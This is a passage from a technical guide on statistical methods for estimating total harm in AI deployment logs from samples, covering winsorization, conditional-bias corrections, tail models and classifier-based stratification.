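Cardot and colleagues propose a criterion that counts every sampled case. It minimises the sum of the absolute conditional biases, each raised to a power q, and they recommend a q of at least 4. As q grows, the result approaches the original rule of Beaumont and colleagues. For the example sample with one severe conversation, a q of 4 would subtract only about 44,000, a q of 10 about 264,000, and the original rule 499,400. The estimate could therefore range from 600,600 to about 1,056,000 depending on the criterion, and the sample gives no basis for choosing one. In tests on household electricity use, Cardot and colleagues found the original rule more accurate than either power. Their data had no group of cases as rare and extreme as the severe conversations here, so the finding may not carry over. An auditor should at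 least commit to a criterion before drawing the sample.

### The same estimate with changed scores or weights

An auditor may want a corrected data file as well as a corrected total, so that anyone who adds up the weighted scores gets the published figure. Winsorization, which lowers values above a cut-off, makes this possible. Favre Martinoz and colleagues show two ways to do it, each with a threshold K for the weighted score dᵢyᵢ.

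Standard winsorization lowers the contribution of any case above the threshold to K. A score yᵢ with dᵢyᵢ > K becomes K/dᵢ. The second form, named after Dalén and Tambay, lets the case count once in full and limits only the part of its weight that represents other conversations. Its new score is

K/dᵢ + (1/dᵢ)(yᵢ − K/dᵢ).

In both forms, the auditor finds K by setting the total reduction equal to ½ (B̂min + B̂max). Under standard winsorization, this means solving

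Σ max(0, dᵢyᵢ − K) = ½ (B̂min + B̂max),

and the Dalén–Tambay form multiplies each term on the left by (dᵢ − 1)/dᵢ. A solution exists if the right-hand side isn't negative and no pair of conversations is more likely to enter the sample together than independent selection would make it. Most single-stage designs meet the second condition. The two thresholds differ, but the estimated totals are identical, because both forms remove the same amount.

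With one severe conversation in the example sample, K is about 500,560 in the standard form and 500,060 in the other. Both forms lower the severe conversation's score from 1,000 to about 500.6. The auditor can get the same estimate by leaving the score at 1,000 and lowering the weight from 1,000 to about 500.6, so the conversation represents itself and about 500 others instead of 999. If the sample contains two severe conversations, the reduction is split between them, and each weight falls to about 750.

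The two forms can differ when weights vary across the log. Standard winsorization can push a weight below 1, so that a conversation the auditor has read counts for less than the harm found in it. It can even reduce the weight of a case in a take-all stratum, where the auditor reads every conversation, although such a case has no conditional bias. The Dalén–Tambay form never lowers a weight below 1 and leaves take-all cases unchanged. It is the better choice for a harm audit because harm that the auditor has read and scored is known and should count in full.

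### Why the cut-off must rise with the sample size

The correction shrinks as the auditor reads more conversations. The next table shows the correction for samples from the example log that contain exactly the expected numbers of mild and severe conversations.

| Conversations read | Severe conversations in the sample | Standard error of the unbiased estimate | Amount subtracted | Score given to each severe conversation |
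|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 499,400 | 501 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 450,000 | 99,500 | 901 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 310,000 | 49,500 | 951 |
| 250,000 | 25 | 200,000 | 19,500 | 981 |

The last column is effectively the cut-off for a single score. As the sample grows, the cut-off rises towards the true score of 1,000 and the estimator approaches the unbiased one. The amount subtracted is inversely proportional to the sample size, while the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so in a large sample the bias is negligible compared with the standard error. This assumes that the worst score stays about the same as the sample grows, which may not hold when the tail is heavy.

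A fixed cut-off, by contrast, can reduce error in a small sample but increase it in a large one. Suppose the auditor always counts a severe conversation as 500. With 10,000 conversations, this halves the mean squared error, because the variance falls to a quarter of its original value and the squared bias adds another quarter. With 250,000 conversations, the bias is still −500,000, but the standard error of the unbiased estimate is only about 200,000. The fixed rule's mean squared error is then more than six times that of the unbiased estimate.

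Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation of a survey with missing answers and 5% outliers. For robust regression, they used the textbook Huber tuning constant of 1.345, which loses only about 5% of efficiency when the data are normally distributed. They also tried a much stricter constant, a looser one, and deleting outliers before fitting an ordinary regression. The table shows the relative efficiency of each method, which is its mean squared error as a percentage of the ordinary method's, when all the outliers were high.

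| Method | Sample of 100 | Sample of 200 | Sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regression, constant 0.1 | 77 | 122 | 267 |
| Robust regression, constant 1.345 | 75 | 118 | 256 |
| Robust regression, constant 2.5 | 74 | 112 | 235 |
| Deleting cases with a standardised residual above 3 | 92 | 111 | 156 |

Every method beat ordinary regression with 100 cases and lost to it with 200. The figures for the standard constant lie almost on a straight line. A line through the figures 75 and 256 predicts 120 for a sample of 200, and the simulation gave 118. A constant bias should produce a line like this, because the ordinary method's variance is inversely proportional to the sample size. Loosening the constant from 1.345 to 2.5 barely changed the pattern.

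When Zhang and colleagues placed the outliers evenly on both sides, the robust methods had relative efficiencies between 53 and 57 at every sample size. The errors from cutting high and low values cancel in that case, so no bias erodes the methods' advantage as the sample grows. Harm scores are never negative, so an auditor can't count on this cancellation.

Their remedy is an adaptive constant, which they set to

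1.345 × (1 + |B*min + B*max| / 2) + (n/N)√n.

Here B*min and B*max are the smallest and largest estimated conditional biases, after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The two nearly cancel when the data are symmetric, so the constant stays near 1.345, but it rises when one side has a long tail. The constant would be about 69 for the sample with one severe conversation in 10,000. The last term brings the method closer to the ordinary one as the auditor reads a larger part of the population. *Robust Estimation and Prediction in the Presence of Influential Units in Surveys* (Teng, 2023) also proposes an adaptive constant based on conditional bias, for surveys without missing answers.

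### Estimating the method's own error

An auditor who publishes the corrected estimate also has to say how accurate it is, and there is no settled way to do this. Beaumont and colleagues suggest estimating the mean squared error as

v(T̂_R) + max{0, (T̂_R − T̂)² − v(T̂_R − T̂)},

where v stands for an estimated variance. The first term covers the variance of the corrected estimate. The second is an estimate of its squared bias, which starts from the squared correction and subtracts the part due to chance.

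The variance of Beaumont and colleagues' estimator is hard to estimate because the correction depends on the smallest and largest conditional biases in the sample, and the usual variance formulas don't apply to minima and maxima. They knew of no method for estimating it, and suggest treating the cut-off c as fixed in advance as a stopgap. The auditor must then compute c after all, and may find more than one answer. In the example sample with one severe conversation, cut-offs of about 51 and 499,550 both give the estimate of 600,600. Beaumont and colleagues suggest using the largest cut-off.

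The stopgap works badly on the example log. The square root of the estimator's true mean squared error is about 890,000. With a fixed c, the formula puts it at about 10,000 when the sample has no severe conversation, 500,000 when it has one and 1,120,000 when it has two. When there is one, the formula also greatly underestimates the bias. The auditor has subtracted 499,400, but the formula squares this amount and then removes the part due to chance, which is nearly all of it, leaving an estimated bias of only about 16,000.

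Cardot and colleagues tested the stopgap against two forms of bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 from 3,994 Irish households, using a week of half-hourly electricity readings. The generalized bootstrap keeps the sample as it is and assigns it new random weights. Gross's method copies each sampled case as many times as its design weight to build an artificial population, then draws new samples from it and recomputes the cut-off in each. The table shows how far the average estimate of the mean squared error was from the true value, for the conditional-bias estimator applied separately to each half-hour. In the stratified design, 10% of the households were in the wrong stratum.

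| Method | Simple random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off treated as fixed | −27% | −17% |
| Generalized bootstrap | +23% | +20% |
| Gross's bootstrap | +4% | 0% |

Treating the cut-off as fixed understates the error because the cut-off varies between samples. Gross's method did well despite the authors' doubts about applying a bootstrap to minima and maxima, but it was the slowest, taking about 80 seconds per sample compared with a few tenths of a second for the fixed cut-off.

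Like any bootstrap, Gross's method can't add severe cases that the sample missed. If a sample of 10,000 contains one severe conversation and 100 mild ones, the method happens to recreate the example log exactly, so it would give the right variance. If the sample contains no severe conversation, the estimated error is again about a hundredth of what it should be. An average across many samples, like the +4% in the table, can hide this failure.

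Confidence intervals raise the same problem. *A comparison of two robust estimation methods for business surveys* (Clark, Kokic and Smith, 2017) studied winsorization and a related family of robust methods. It found that intervals contained the true value much more often when they were built from the percentiles of bootstrap estimates.

Later work has focused on surveys with missing answers. Zhang (2024), in *Robust imputation methods in the presence of influential units in surveys*, examined an approximate formula and a bootstrap for methods with adaptive constants. Chen, who co-wrote the simulation with 5% outliers, presented resampling methods for the same purpose in an October 2026 talk, *Robust imputation procedures in the presence of influential survey data*. The talk's abstract still describes estimating the mean squared error as a challenging problem, thirteen years after the original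 paper.

### Extensions to other kinds of estimate

Beaumont and colleagues also apply their method to regression estimates, which improve the total by using information available for the whole population, such as a classifier's risk score for every conversation in a deployment log. The auditor predicts severity from the risk score, and the conditional bias then depends on the residual, which is the actual severity minus the predicted severity. If the auditor scored a severe conversation at 1,000 and the prediction was 900, its conditional bias would be about 100,000 instead of 999,000. If the classifier missed the conversation and the prediction was near zero, the conditional bias would be almost unchanged, so the method corrects mainly for severe cases that the classifier missed.

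Some sampled conversations may have no score, for example because the labeller could not decide. *Efficient multiply robust imputation in the presence of influential units in surveys* (Chen, Haziza and Michal, 2020) adapts the estimator to surveys that fill in missing values using several models. The procedure for filling in values remains valid in large samples if at least one model is right, and the correction limits the influence of extreme answers on the filled-in values. Others have extended the method to samples drawn in two phases. For simpler designs, *Robustness in survey sampling using the conditional bias approach with R implementation* (Favre-Martinoz, Ruiz-Gazen and colleagues, 2017) provides R functions that compute the conditional biases, the robust estimate and the changed weights.

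The electricity study extends the method to totals that change over time, which an auditor could use to track harm by the hour or day. The simplest version applies the correction separately at each point in time. A single very influential case can then make the cut-off change abruptly from one moment to the next, which was one reason Cardot and colleagues looked for a smoother criterion.

Correcting the estimate for each category of harm separately can make their sum too low, because each category has its own worst case and so gets its own subtraction. Suppose the auditor reads 100,000 conversations from the example log and finds ten severe ones, each in a different category, with the 1,000 mild ones spread evenly across the ten categories. The unbiased estimate is 110,000 for each category and 1,100,000 overall. Correcting the overall total subtracts about 49,500 once and gives 1,050,500.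 Correcting each category separately subtracts about 49,500 ten times, and the ten estimates sum to 605,000. In a simulation by Favre Martinoz and colleagues with five strata, the sum of the separately corrected estimates was on average 5.7% too low, compared with 2.8% for a single correction to the overall total.

They resolve the conflict by computing the overall estimate first and then adjusting the category estimates as little as possible to make them add up to it. The simplest adjustment multiplies every category by the same factor, here about 1.74, which raises each from 60,500 to about 105,100. An auditor can also adjust the less precise category estimates more, and can cap each one at its unbiased estimate.

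## Borrow knowledge of the tail from past data or a model

The conditional-bias estimator uses only the current sample, which contains very little information about rare severe cases. If a sample of 10,000 conversations from a log of 10 million contains one severe case, a 95% interval for the number in the whole log is about 25 to 5,600. Some survey methods therefore add information from earlier rounds of the same survey or from a mathematical model of how large values are distributed.

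### The cut-off with the smallest error

Kokic and Bell designed their 1994 method for stratified random samples. It sets a cut-off K for each stratum and uses the Dalén–Tambay form of winsorization, which applies the cut-off to the unweighted scores. A score y above K with design weight d then contributes y + (d − 1)K instead of dy. Dalén (1987) reports in *Practical Estimators of a Population Total* that he applied the technique successfully to a Swedish survey of financial enterprises.

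Lowering K reduces the variance but makes the bias larger. Kokic and Bell look for the K that minimises the mean squared error, and a proof in Clark and colleagues shows where it lies. Suppose the auditor raises the cut-off for one sampled conversation by a small amount δ. This matters only if the score exceeds the cut-off, which happens with some probability p. The change adds 2p(d − 1)²(K − μ)δ to the variance, where μ is the mean score after winsorization. It also takes 2p(d − 1)Lδ off the squared bias, where L is the size of the bias in the estimated total. The best cut-off is where these two amounts are equal:

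K = μ + L/(d − 1).

The probability p cancels, so the result holds for any distribution of scores. (Kokic and Bell's formula uses the ordinary stratum mean for μ, which makes little difference when harm is rare.) A conversation that scores exactly K has a conditional bias of about (d − 1)(K − μ), which equals L. The optimal rule therefore caps each conversation's influence at the size of the bias that the capping causes.

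L and K depend on each other, so the auditor has to solve for both. For each conversation in the past data, the auditor computes its influence, X = (d − 1)(y − μ). L is then the solution of

L = Σ nₕ × (average of max(0, X − L) in stratum h), summed over the strata,

where nₕ is the number of conversations to be read in stratum h. The right-hand side falls as L rises, so there is exactly one solution.

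In the example log, a severe conversation has an influence of about 999,000, and a sample of 10,000 contains one on average. The equation becomes L = 999,000 − L, so L is about 499,500 and K is about 500. In general, K is about 1,000 × λ/(1 + λ). The table assumes that the past data describe the current log perfectly.

| Conversations read | Expected severe count (λ) | Best cut-off | Average error of the estimated total | Relative efficiency |
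|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 500 | −45% | 50 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 833 | −15% | 83 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 909 | −8% | 91 |
| 250,000 | 25 | 962 | −3% | 96 |

With 10,000 conversations, Kokic and Bell's cut-off halves the mean squared error, while the conditional-bias estimator reduces it by only about a fifth. When the sample contains one severe conversation, both estimates are about 600,600. When it contains two, the conditional-bias estimator still subtracts about half a million only once and gives 1,600,700. Kokic and Bell's cut-off halves the contribution of each severe conversation and gives about 1,101,000, which nearly equals the true total.

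But the estimate is 45% too low on average, even with perfect past data. Neither method helps with the 37% of samples that contain no severe conversation, because a cut-off can only lower an estimate.

### Where the past data come from

The derivation assumes that the cut-off is independent of the sample it is applied to. An earlier audit is the obvious source, but it can miss severe cases just as the current one can. If an auditor sets the cut-off from a single earlier sample of 100 mild conversations and no severe ones, the solution is L ≈ 979 and K ≈ 0.99. A severe conversation in the next sample then adds about 2,000 to the estimated total instead of 1,000,000.

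Pooling several audits mostly avoids this. Twelve samples of 10,000 conversations contain 12 severe ones on average and typically between 8 and 16, which gives a cut-off between about 400 and 570.

Clark and colleagues tested pooling on an artificial population modelled on the UK's monthly survey of retail sales. To create outliers, they multiplied the sales of 0.2% of businesses by ten, which put about ten extreme cases in each monthly sample. They calculated cut-offs from the first twelve months and applied them to months 28 and 29, when the only businesses still in the sample were those that are always surveyed. The typical error in total sales fell from 0.87% to 0.80%, a relative efficiency of about 85. A cut-off calculated from the current month alone reduced the error by only about half as much. The result is similar in the example log, where the relative efficiency is about 69 with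 a cut-off from the current sample and 50 with one from perfect past data.

France's statistical office, INSEE, has had to find substitutes for past data in its business surveys. Its staff long handled an extreme business by setting its weight to 1 and reweighting the others in its stratum. Deroyon, Favre-Martinoz and Fizzala (2018), in *Les seuils de Kokic et Bell performants dans d’autres cadres*, object that this leaves to personal judgement both when a business counts as extreme and why its weight should be exactly 1. Kokic and Bell's method resolves both, but it needs independent observations for every stratum, which are hard to find without an earlier edition of the survey. INSEE often winsorizes turnover instead, which it knows for every business on its register, and then reduces each business's weight in proportion.

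An auditor could do the same with a classifier's risk score, which is available for every conversation in the log. Turnover works because it correlates with most of what business surveys measure. A risk score would work only to the extent that it is high for the severe conversations, and the severe conversations that the classifier missed have the most influence on the estimate.

### Clark's version

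Robert Clark's 1995 thesis extended the method to ratio estimators, which predict each unit's value as a multiple of a known quantity, such as when predicting a shop's sales from its registered turnover. Each conversation then gets its own cut-off, equal to its predicted severity plus L/(d − 1). If L is 500,000, a conversation that the auditor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading has a cut-off about 500 points above its prediction. If the chance was 1 in 10, the cut-off is about 55,600 points above the prediction, so a score of 1,000 is unchanged.

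Mulry, Oliver and colleagues (2016), in *A cautionary note on Clark Winsorization*, studied the method in the US Census Bureau's monthly retail survey. They took a simulated sample of 147 businesses, inserted one or two extreme values and recorded which values the method lowered. The result depended heavily on how many extreme values the sample contained. The method slightly lowered several ordinary values when there were no extreme ones. When there were two, it left the ordinary values alone, but one extreme value could keep the method from detecting the other, a problem called masking.

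Both effects occur in the example log if the auditor calculates the cut-off from the current sample. When the sample contains no severe conversation, the cut-off is 0.99, so the method reduces each mild case by about 1%. If a sample contains one conversation that scores 1,000 and another that scores 400, the cut-off is about 500 and the second conversation counts in full. If that conversation had been the only severe case in the sample, the cut-off would have been about 200 and the method would have halved its contribution.

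Mulry and colleagues worry about masking because a statistical office wants to find and treat every influential value. Masking matters less in a harm audit, because leaving the second case at full weight reduces the bias. It is harder to defend counting the same conversation as 400,000 or 200,000 depending on what else the auditor happened to draw. A cut-off fixed from past data avoids this. Mulry and colleagues suggest that averaging L over several earlier months may reduce masking, but they did not test it.

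A fixed cut-off also suits comparisons over time. Clark and colleagues recommend updating L rarely, because the biases in two successive months then roughly cancel when the auditor subtracts one estimate from the other. In their retail test, winsorization improved estimates of monthly change more than estimates of the total, and reduced the error for some industry groups by as much as 36%. But the test population did not change from month to month. If the number of severe conversations in the example log doubled while the cut-off stayed at 500, total harm would rise by 1,000,000, but the winsorized estimate, though steadier, would rise by only 500,000 on average.

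### When past and current data differ

Deroyon and Favre-Martinoz compared the two approaches in a simulation. They used their own extension of Kokic and Bell's method to Poisson sampling, so the results are only indirect evidence about the original method. They generated 1,000 artificial past populations of 5,000 units and calculated a cut-off from each. They then tested each cut-off on 10,000 new populations, drawing a sample of about 500 from each. The conditional-bias estimator used only the current sample. The table gives the median relative efficiency over the 1,000 cut-offs, with the worst result in parentheses.

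| Outliers in the past data | Outliers in the current data | Kokic–Bell | Conditional bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| 1% | 1% | 50 (109) | 62 (91) |
| 1% | 10% | 82 (537) | 66 (89) |
| 10% | 1% | 70 (100) | 62 (91) |

When the past data matched the current data, Kokic–Bell was usually more accurate, as expected of a method that minimises mean squared error. It lost that advantage when the current data contained ten times as many outliers as the past data. It was then less accurate than the untreated estimate in more than a quarter of the runs, and its relative efficiency was 138 or higher in the worst quarter. Its median bias was −13.9%, compared with −4.6% for the conditional-bias estimator. The conditional-bias estimator was more accurate than the untreated estimate in every run that included outliers.

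When the past data instead had too many outliers, the damage was much smaller, and Kokic–Bell was never worse than no treatment. This is because a cut-off that is too high only loses some of the possible gain, whereas one that is too low can add more squared bias than it removes in variance. In the example log, as the cut-off rises from its best value towards 1,000, the mean squared error rises steadily towards that of the unbiased estimate and never exceeds it.

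Suppose the auditor reads 100,000 conversations from the example log but takes the cut-off from an older log with only 100 severe conversations. The best cut-off is 500 for the older log and 909 for the current one. With a cut-off of 500, the estimated total for the current log is 45% too low on average, and its mean squared error is about 2.7 times that of the unbiased estimate.

With only 10,000 conversations, the same mismatch gives a cut-off of about 91. The average estimate is about 190,000, which is 83% too low, yet the relative efficiency is still about 83. An auditor who judges past data only by whether it lowers the mean squared error could miss that the estimate leaves out most of the harm.

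### The French wage survey

Deroyon and Favre-Martinoz also tested the methods on INSEE's survey of labour costs and earnings, which covers about 17,000 workplaces and 150,000 employees a year. The survey's main result is the average hourly wage in each sector, which a top executive or professional athlete in the sample can change considerably. Social security files record every employee's pay and hours, so they could draw 5,000 samples using the survey's design and compare each estimate with the true average.

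The original Kokic–Bell method and the conditional-bias estimator performed about equally well. Both reduced the mean squared error in almost every sector, and the exceptions were mostly sectors where the error was already small. Neither method's assumptions held exactly, because the survey samples workplaces and then employees within them. The researchers applied Kokic–Bell as if the survey drew employees directly by stratified random sampling, and the conditional-bias estimator as if it drew them by Poisson sampling.

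The comparison gave Kokic–Bell an advantage, because the researchers set its cut-offs using the same files they used to measure the errors. They didn't use earlier editions of the survey because INSEE's tests on another business survey had given disappointing results. Those tests had few past responses in each stratum, which made the cut-offs so imprecise that they caught too many businesses or missed influential ones.

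The Poisson version of Kokic–Bell did worse than no treatment in every sector. Its relative efficiency averaged 1,858 across the sectors and ranged from 128 to 8,606. In the worst sector, its mean squared error was 86 times as large as with no treatment. It also did badly on average in finer groupings by region and by workforce size.

This version assumes that a value multiplied by its weight has the same expected size for every unit in a group. That is true when each unit's chance of selection is proportional to its value. The researchers built their artificial populations to fit this assumption, apart from the added outliers, but the wage survey's selection probabilities were not proportional to the quantity they winsorized. They suggest that the method is more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the values than to wrong assumptions about the sampling design, but they did not test this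 explanation.

An auditor who reads riskier conversations more often could easily make the same mistake. The Poisson version requires the chance of reading a conversation to be proportional to its severity, and a classifier doesn't come close to that if most of the conversations it flags are harmless. The auditor could instead divide the log into strata by risk score and use the original method.

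### Fitting a lognormal distribution

Instead of lowering the extreme scores, an auditor can fit a distribution to the harmful conversations and calculate the total from the fit. A common choice for skewed economic data is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution. If the logarithms have mean m and standard deviation s, the mean value is

exp(m + s²/2).

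The auditor multiplies this mean by the estimated number of harmful conversations. Conversations that score zero need separate treatment because zero has no logarithm. Every harmful conversation in the sample helps to estimate m and s, so the result depends less on one severe case. But it also depends heavily on s, because the formula squares s before taking the exponential. With m = 0, the mean is 7.4 if s is 2 and 90 if s is 3.

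In *Transformed Variables in Survey Sampling*, Chambers and Dorfman tested an estimator of this kind by Karlberg. It predicts the logarithm of each value from a known quantity, then corrects for the bias of converting back from logarithms. In one test, they drew 1,000 simple random samples of 50 from 768 UK businesses and estimated total wages. Karlberg's estimator had a typical error of 45% of the total, compared with 55% for the simple weighted sum and 31% for an ordinary ratio estimator, and its estimates were 29% too high on average. Fitting the model by robust regression cut the error to 27%. When the samples were stratified by size, Karlberg's estimator had an error of 8% even without robust regression, compared with 11% for the ratio estimator.

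Robust fitting helped because taking logarithms reduces the influence of very large values but increases that of very small ones. A few tiny wage bills can tilt the fitted line and so change the predictions for the largest businesses. In a harm audit, the difference between scores of 0.01 and 1 would affect the fit as much as the difference between 10 and 1,000, even though the first difference hardly changes the total.

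When the model is wrong, the estimate can be far too low, as it is for the example log. A sample with 100 mild conversations and one severe one gives m ≈ 0.07 and s ≈ 0.69, so the estimated mean score of a harmful conversation is about 1.36 and the estimated total is about 137,000, an eighth of the true total. This log is an unfair test of any smooth curve because it is invented and has only two levels of harm. But a real log could contain many mild harms and a small, separate group of severe ones, and a curve fitted mainly to the mild harms would miss the severe ones in the same way.

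### Fitting a Pareto tail

An auditor can avoid this problem by fitting a distribution to the severe cases alone. If severities above a threshold u follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, their mean is

uα/(α − 1), provided that α is greater than 1.

Suppose that a log contains 1,000 conversations that score at least 1,000 each, and that their scores follow a Pareto distribution. The expected severe harm depends on α as follows:

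| Tail index (α) | Mean severity as a multiple of the threshold | Expected severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1,500,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3,000,000 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 6,000,000 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 11,000,000 |
| 1.05 | 21 | 21,000,000 |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite |

An error in α makes little difference when α is between 2 and 3, but mistaking an α of 1.1 for 1.05 nearly doubles the answer. These figures are averages over all the logs that such a process could produce. When α is close to 1, a few logs with enormous cases raise the average, so the total in a typical log is lower than that average.

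The usual way to estimate α is the Hill estimator. The auditor divides each of the k largest scores by the (k+1)th-largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The estimate is one divided by that average, and its standard error is about α/√k. If the true α is 1.2 and the auditor has 25 severe cases, the range within one standard error is 0.96 to 1.44, which puts the multiple anywhere from 3.3 to infinity. With 100 cases, the multiple still ranges from about 4 to 13. In the example log, finding 100 severe conversations requires a random sample of about a million.

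Choosing k is difficult because real tails are only approximately Pareto. A small k leaves too few cases, while a large k biases the estimate by including scores from outside the tail. In 2001, Peng proposed an estimator of the mean that uses the Pareto formula for the k largest values and the ordinary average for the rest. It works when α is between 1 and 2, where the variance is infinite and the usual central limit theorem doesn't apply, but it can have a large bias.

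Brahimi, Meraghni and colleagues (2018), in *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution*, reduce this bias by describing the tail with two terms. The share of values above x is approximately

c x^(−α) + d x^(−β), with β greater than α,

where c and d are constants (this d is not the design weight). The first term is the Pareto tail, and the second describes how the data depart from it at moderate values and fades as x grows. The method estimates all four quantities from the largest values and calculates the mean of the tail from the two-term curve.

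In a simulation with α = 1.5 and a true mean of 2.68, Brahimi and colleagues' method gave an average estimate of 3.09 from samples of 500, compared with 3.37 for Peng's method. Both overstated the mean, the new method by 15% and Peng's by 26%. The paper also reports lower root mean squared errors for the new method, but many of the printed values are smaller than the corresponding biases, which is impossible, so the biases are the safer evidence. The simulation compared the new method only with Peng's, so it doesn't show whether the new method beats an ordinary average.

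Their confidence intervals were also too narrow. When α was 1.5, nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean 67% of the time with samples of 500 and 80% with samples of 1,000. When α was 1.7, the figures were 73% and 83%. These conditions were favourable, because every observation came from a single heavy-tailed distribution that satisfied the method's assumptions. By comparison, a sample of 10,000 conversations from the example log contains only about 100 harmful ones of any kind. If harm from conversations has a tail index below 1, as some estimates for cyber losses do, the mean is infinite and no estimator of it can work.

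### Old logs and changing systems

Deployment logs can change much faster than the business surveys for which Kokic and Bell designed their method. Between two audits, a developer may replace the model, give it tools to act on a user's behalf, or open it to a new group of users. People may also find and share a way around its safeguards. Each of these can change how often severe cases occur and how bad they are. If severe cases become more common, the old cut-off is too low, which is the more damaging kind of mismatch in the 2018 simulation.

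The figures from Trout and colleagues suggest that incidents per unit of use have fallen, which would make old cut-offs too high and therefore fairly safe. But they also suggest that the worst losses have grown, which would make old cut-offs too low for the cases that matter most.

Old data can give a better estimate than one new sample, even if severe cases have become considerably more or less common. Suppose twelve earlier audits of 10,000 conversations each came from logs like the example log. An auditor could ignore the new sample and project severe harm from the pooled rate in the earlier audits. The standard error would be about 290,000, and any change since those audits could add bias. If the severity of each case has stayed the same, this projection has a lower mean squared error than the new unbiased estimate as long as severe conversations are between about 0.42 and 2.6 times as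 common as before. It also gives a usable estimate when the new sample contains no severe case, which a cut-off cannot do.

The auditor can then check the old data against the new sample. If severe conversations are as common as before, a sample of 10,000 contains four or more only 2% of the time. If they have become ten times as common, it does so 99% of the time. A sample too small to estimate the total can therefore still reveal a large increase, and if it does, the auditor should stop using the old cut-off. A large decrease is harder to detect, because a sample with no severe cases is common whether or not the rate has fallen, but a cut-off that is too high does less harm than one that is too low.

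This check covers how often severe cases occur, but one or two new cases provide almost no evidence about whether the worst have become worse. Public incident records can help because they include extreme cases that a single audit would probably miss. However, they are a poor guide to frequency, and they make the tail look heavier than it is because journalists are more likely to report grave harms than minor ones. If the chance of a report rises with the square root of severity, a tail index of 1.7 looks like 1.2 in the records. An auditor who used 1.2 in the Pareto formula would estimate a mean severity about two and a half times the true value.

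A developer can also lower the estimate by choosing past data from a period with few severe cases, which produces a low cut-off. The auditor should therefore name the earlier logs and fix the cut-off before drawing the new sample. The auditor should also publish the unbiased estimate beside the winsorized one, so that readers can see how much the cut-off lowered the estimate.

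## Change which conversations are read

In a simple random sample of 10,000 conversations from the example log, nearly all are harmless and about one is severe. With cut-offs and tail models, an auditor keeps such a sample and tries to correct the estimate afterwards. The auditor can instead run an automated classifier over the whole log, which takes little effort, and read conversations with high risk scores at much higher rates. The design weights correct for the uneven reading, so the estimated total is unbiased, and the classifier's quality affects only how much the estimate varies.

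### Take-all strata

When statistical agencies survey businesses, they include all of the largest firms. These firms form a take-all stratum, which adds no sampling error. *On the stratification of skewed populations* (1988) gives an algorithm for setting the boundary between the take-all stratum and the sampled strata so that a survey reaches a given precision with the fewest units.

Always including the most extreme units can reduce the sample size needed. *The construction of stratified designs in R with the package stratification* (Baillargeon and Rivest, 2011) gives an example using 284 Swedish municipalities, three of which have far more valuable real estate than the rest. With one standard way of forming strata, estimating the average value with a standard error of 5% takes a sample of 41 municipalities. If the three extreme ones are always included, 19 are enough.

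That calculation assumes the statistician can form strata using the quantity the survey is meant to measure. When Baillargeon and Rivest used the same 19-municipality design to estimate tax revenue, the standard error was 7.4%, and they needed a sample of 36 to get it below 5%. The auditor has the same problem, because she forms strata from a risk score but is estimating a total that depends on severity.

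### The example log, redesigned

Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 conversations in the example log, including 900 of the 1,000 severe ones and, to keep the arithmetic simple, none of the mild ones. The auditor reads all 5,000 and uses the other 5,000 readings on a simple random sample of the remaining 9,995,000, which gives each sampled conversation a weight of 1,999. The classifier is good, since almost one in five of the conversations it flags is severe, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole log.

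Nearly all the variance now comes from the 100 severe conversations that the classifier missed. There are a tenth as many of them as before, but each has twice the weight, so the variance falls to a fifth. The standard error falls from about 1,000,000 to 447,000.

| Missed severe conversations in the sample | Chance | Estimated total harm (truth: 1,100,000) | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
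| 0 | 95% | about 1,000,000 | 970,000 to 1,030,000 |
| 1 | 5% | about 3,000,000 | −920,000 to 6,920,000 |
| 2 or more | 0.1% | about 5,000,000 or more | wider still |

The standard error understates the improvement for most samples. In 95% of them, the estimate is only about 9% too low, because the auditor has found 900,000 points of harm directly and lacks only the 100,000 from the missed conversations. In the other 5%, the sample includes one of those missed conversations, which adds about 2,000,000 to the estimate and makes it nearly three times the true total.

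However, the confidence interval now contains the true total in only about 5% of samples, compared with 63% under simple random sampling. In a typical sample, the auditor's estimated standard error is about 14,000, because nothing in the sample shows that the classifier missed anything.

### Severe conversations in the wrong stratum

The 100 missed conversations are stratum jumpers. Each has a conditional bias of about 1,998,000, twice its value in the simple random sample, so the redesigned sample may still need a limit on influence.

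The result depends heavily on how many severe conversations the classifier misses. In the table, the number of flagged conversations stays at 5,000, and only the number of severe ones among them changes.

| Severe conversations flagged | Missed | Standard error | Chance that the sample includes a missed one | Estimate when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 700 | 1,180,000 | 30% | 400,000 |
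| 500 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 22% | 600,000 |
| 900 | 100 | 447,000 | 5% | 1,000,000 |
| 950 | 50 | 316,000 | 2% | 1,050,000 |
| 990 | 10 | 142,000 | 0.5% | 1,090,000 |

A classifier that finds half the severe conversations does not reduce the standard error, because halving the number missed is offset by doubling the weight of each one. One that finds fewer than half makes the standard error larger than it would be under simple random sampling.

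The 10% miss rate in the redesigned example is at the top of the 5% to 10% range that Favre Martinoz and colleagues give for stratum jumpers in business surveys. But their range covers all firms in the wrong stratum, large and small, which are usually there because of an error in the business register, such as an outdated entry. A classifier's miss rate for severe conversations could easily be higher than 10%, especially where users word their requests to avoid detection.

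Favre Martinoz and colleagues also describe influential cases that arise when the register is accurate but irrelevant. For example, in Statistics Canada's survey of water use on farms, irrigation in a given year depends partly on the weather, but the strata aren't based on weather. Similarly, a classifier trained to detect suicidal users could be irrelevant to fraud. To estimate total harm, an auditor needs scores that cover every kind of harm, but a new kind may not have a classifier yet.

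A design can also create very influential cases by sampling too few units from a large stratum. Bocci and Beaumont (2006), in *Dealing with the Problem of Combined Reports at the Sampling Design Stage*, tested a new design for a Canadian workplace survey. Employers with several locations often reported figures for all of them together, so the new design took only three such workplaces from each stratum. For spending on non-wage benefits in Ontario's retail trade, the 95th percentile of the workplaces' conditional biases fell by about 40%, but the largest value rose almost twelvefold because three workplaces could represent a large stratum.

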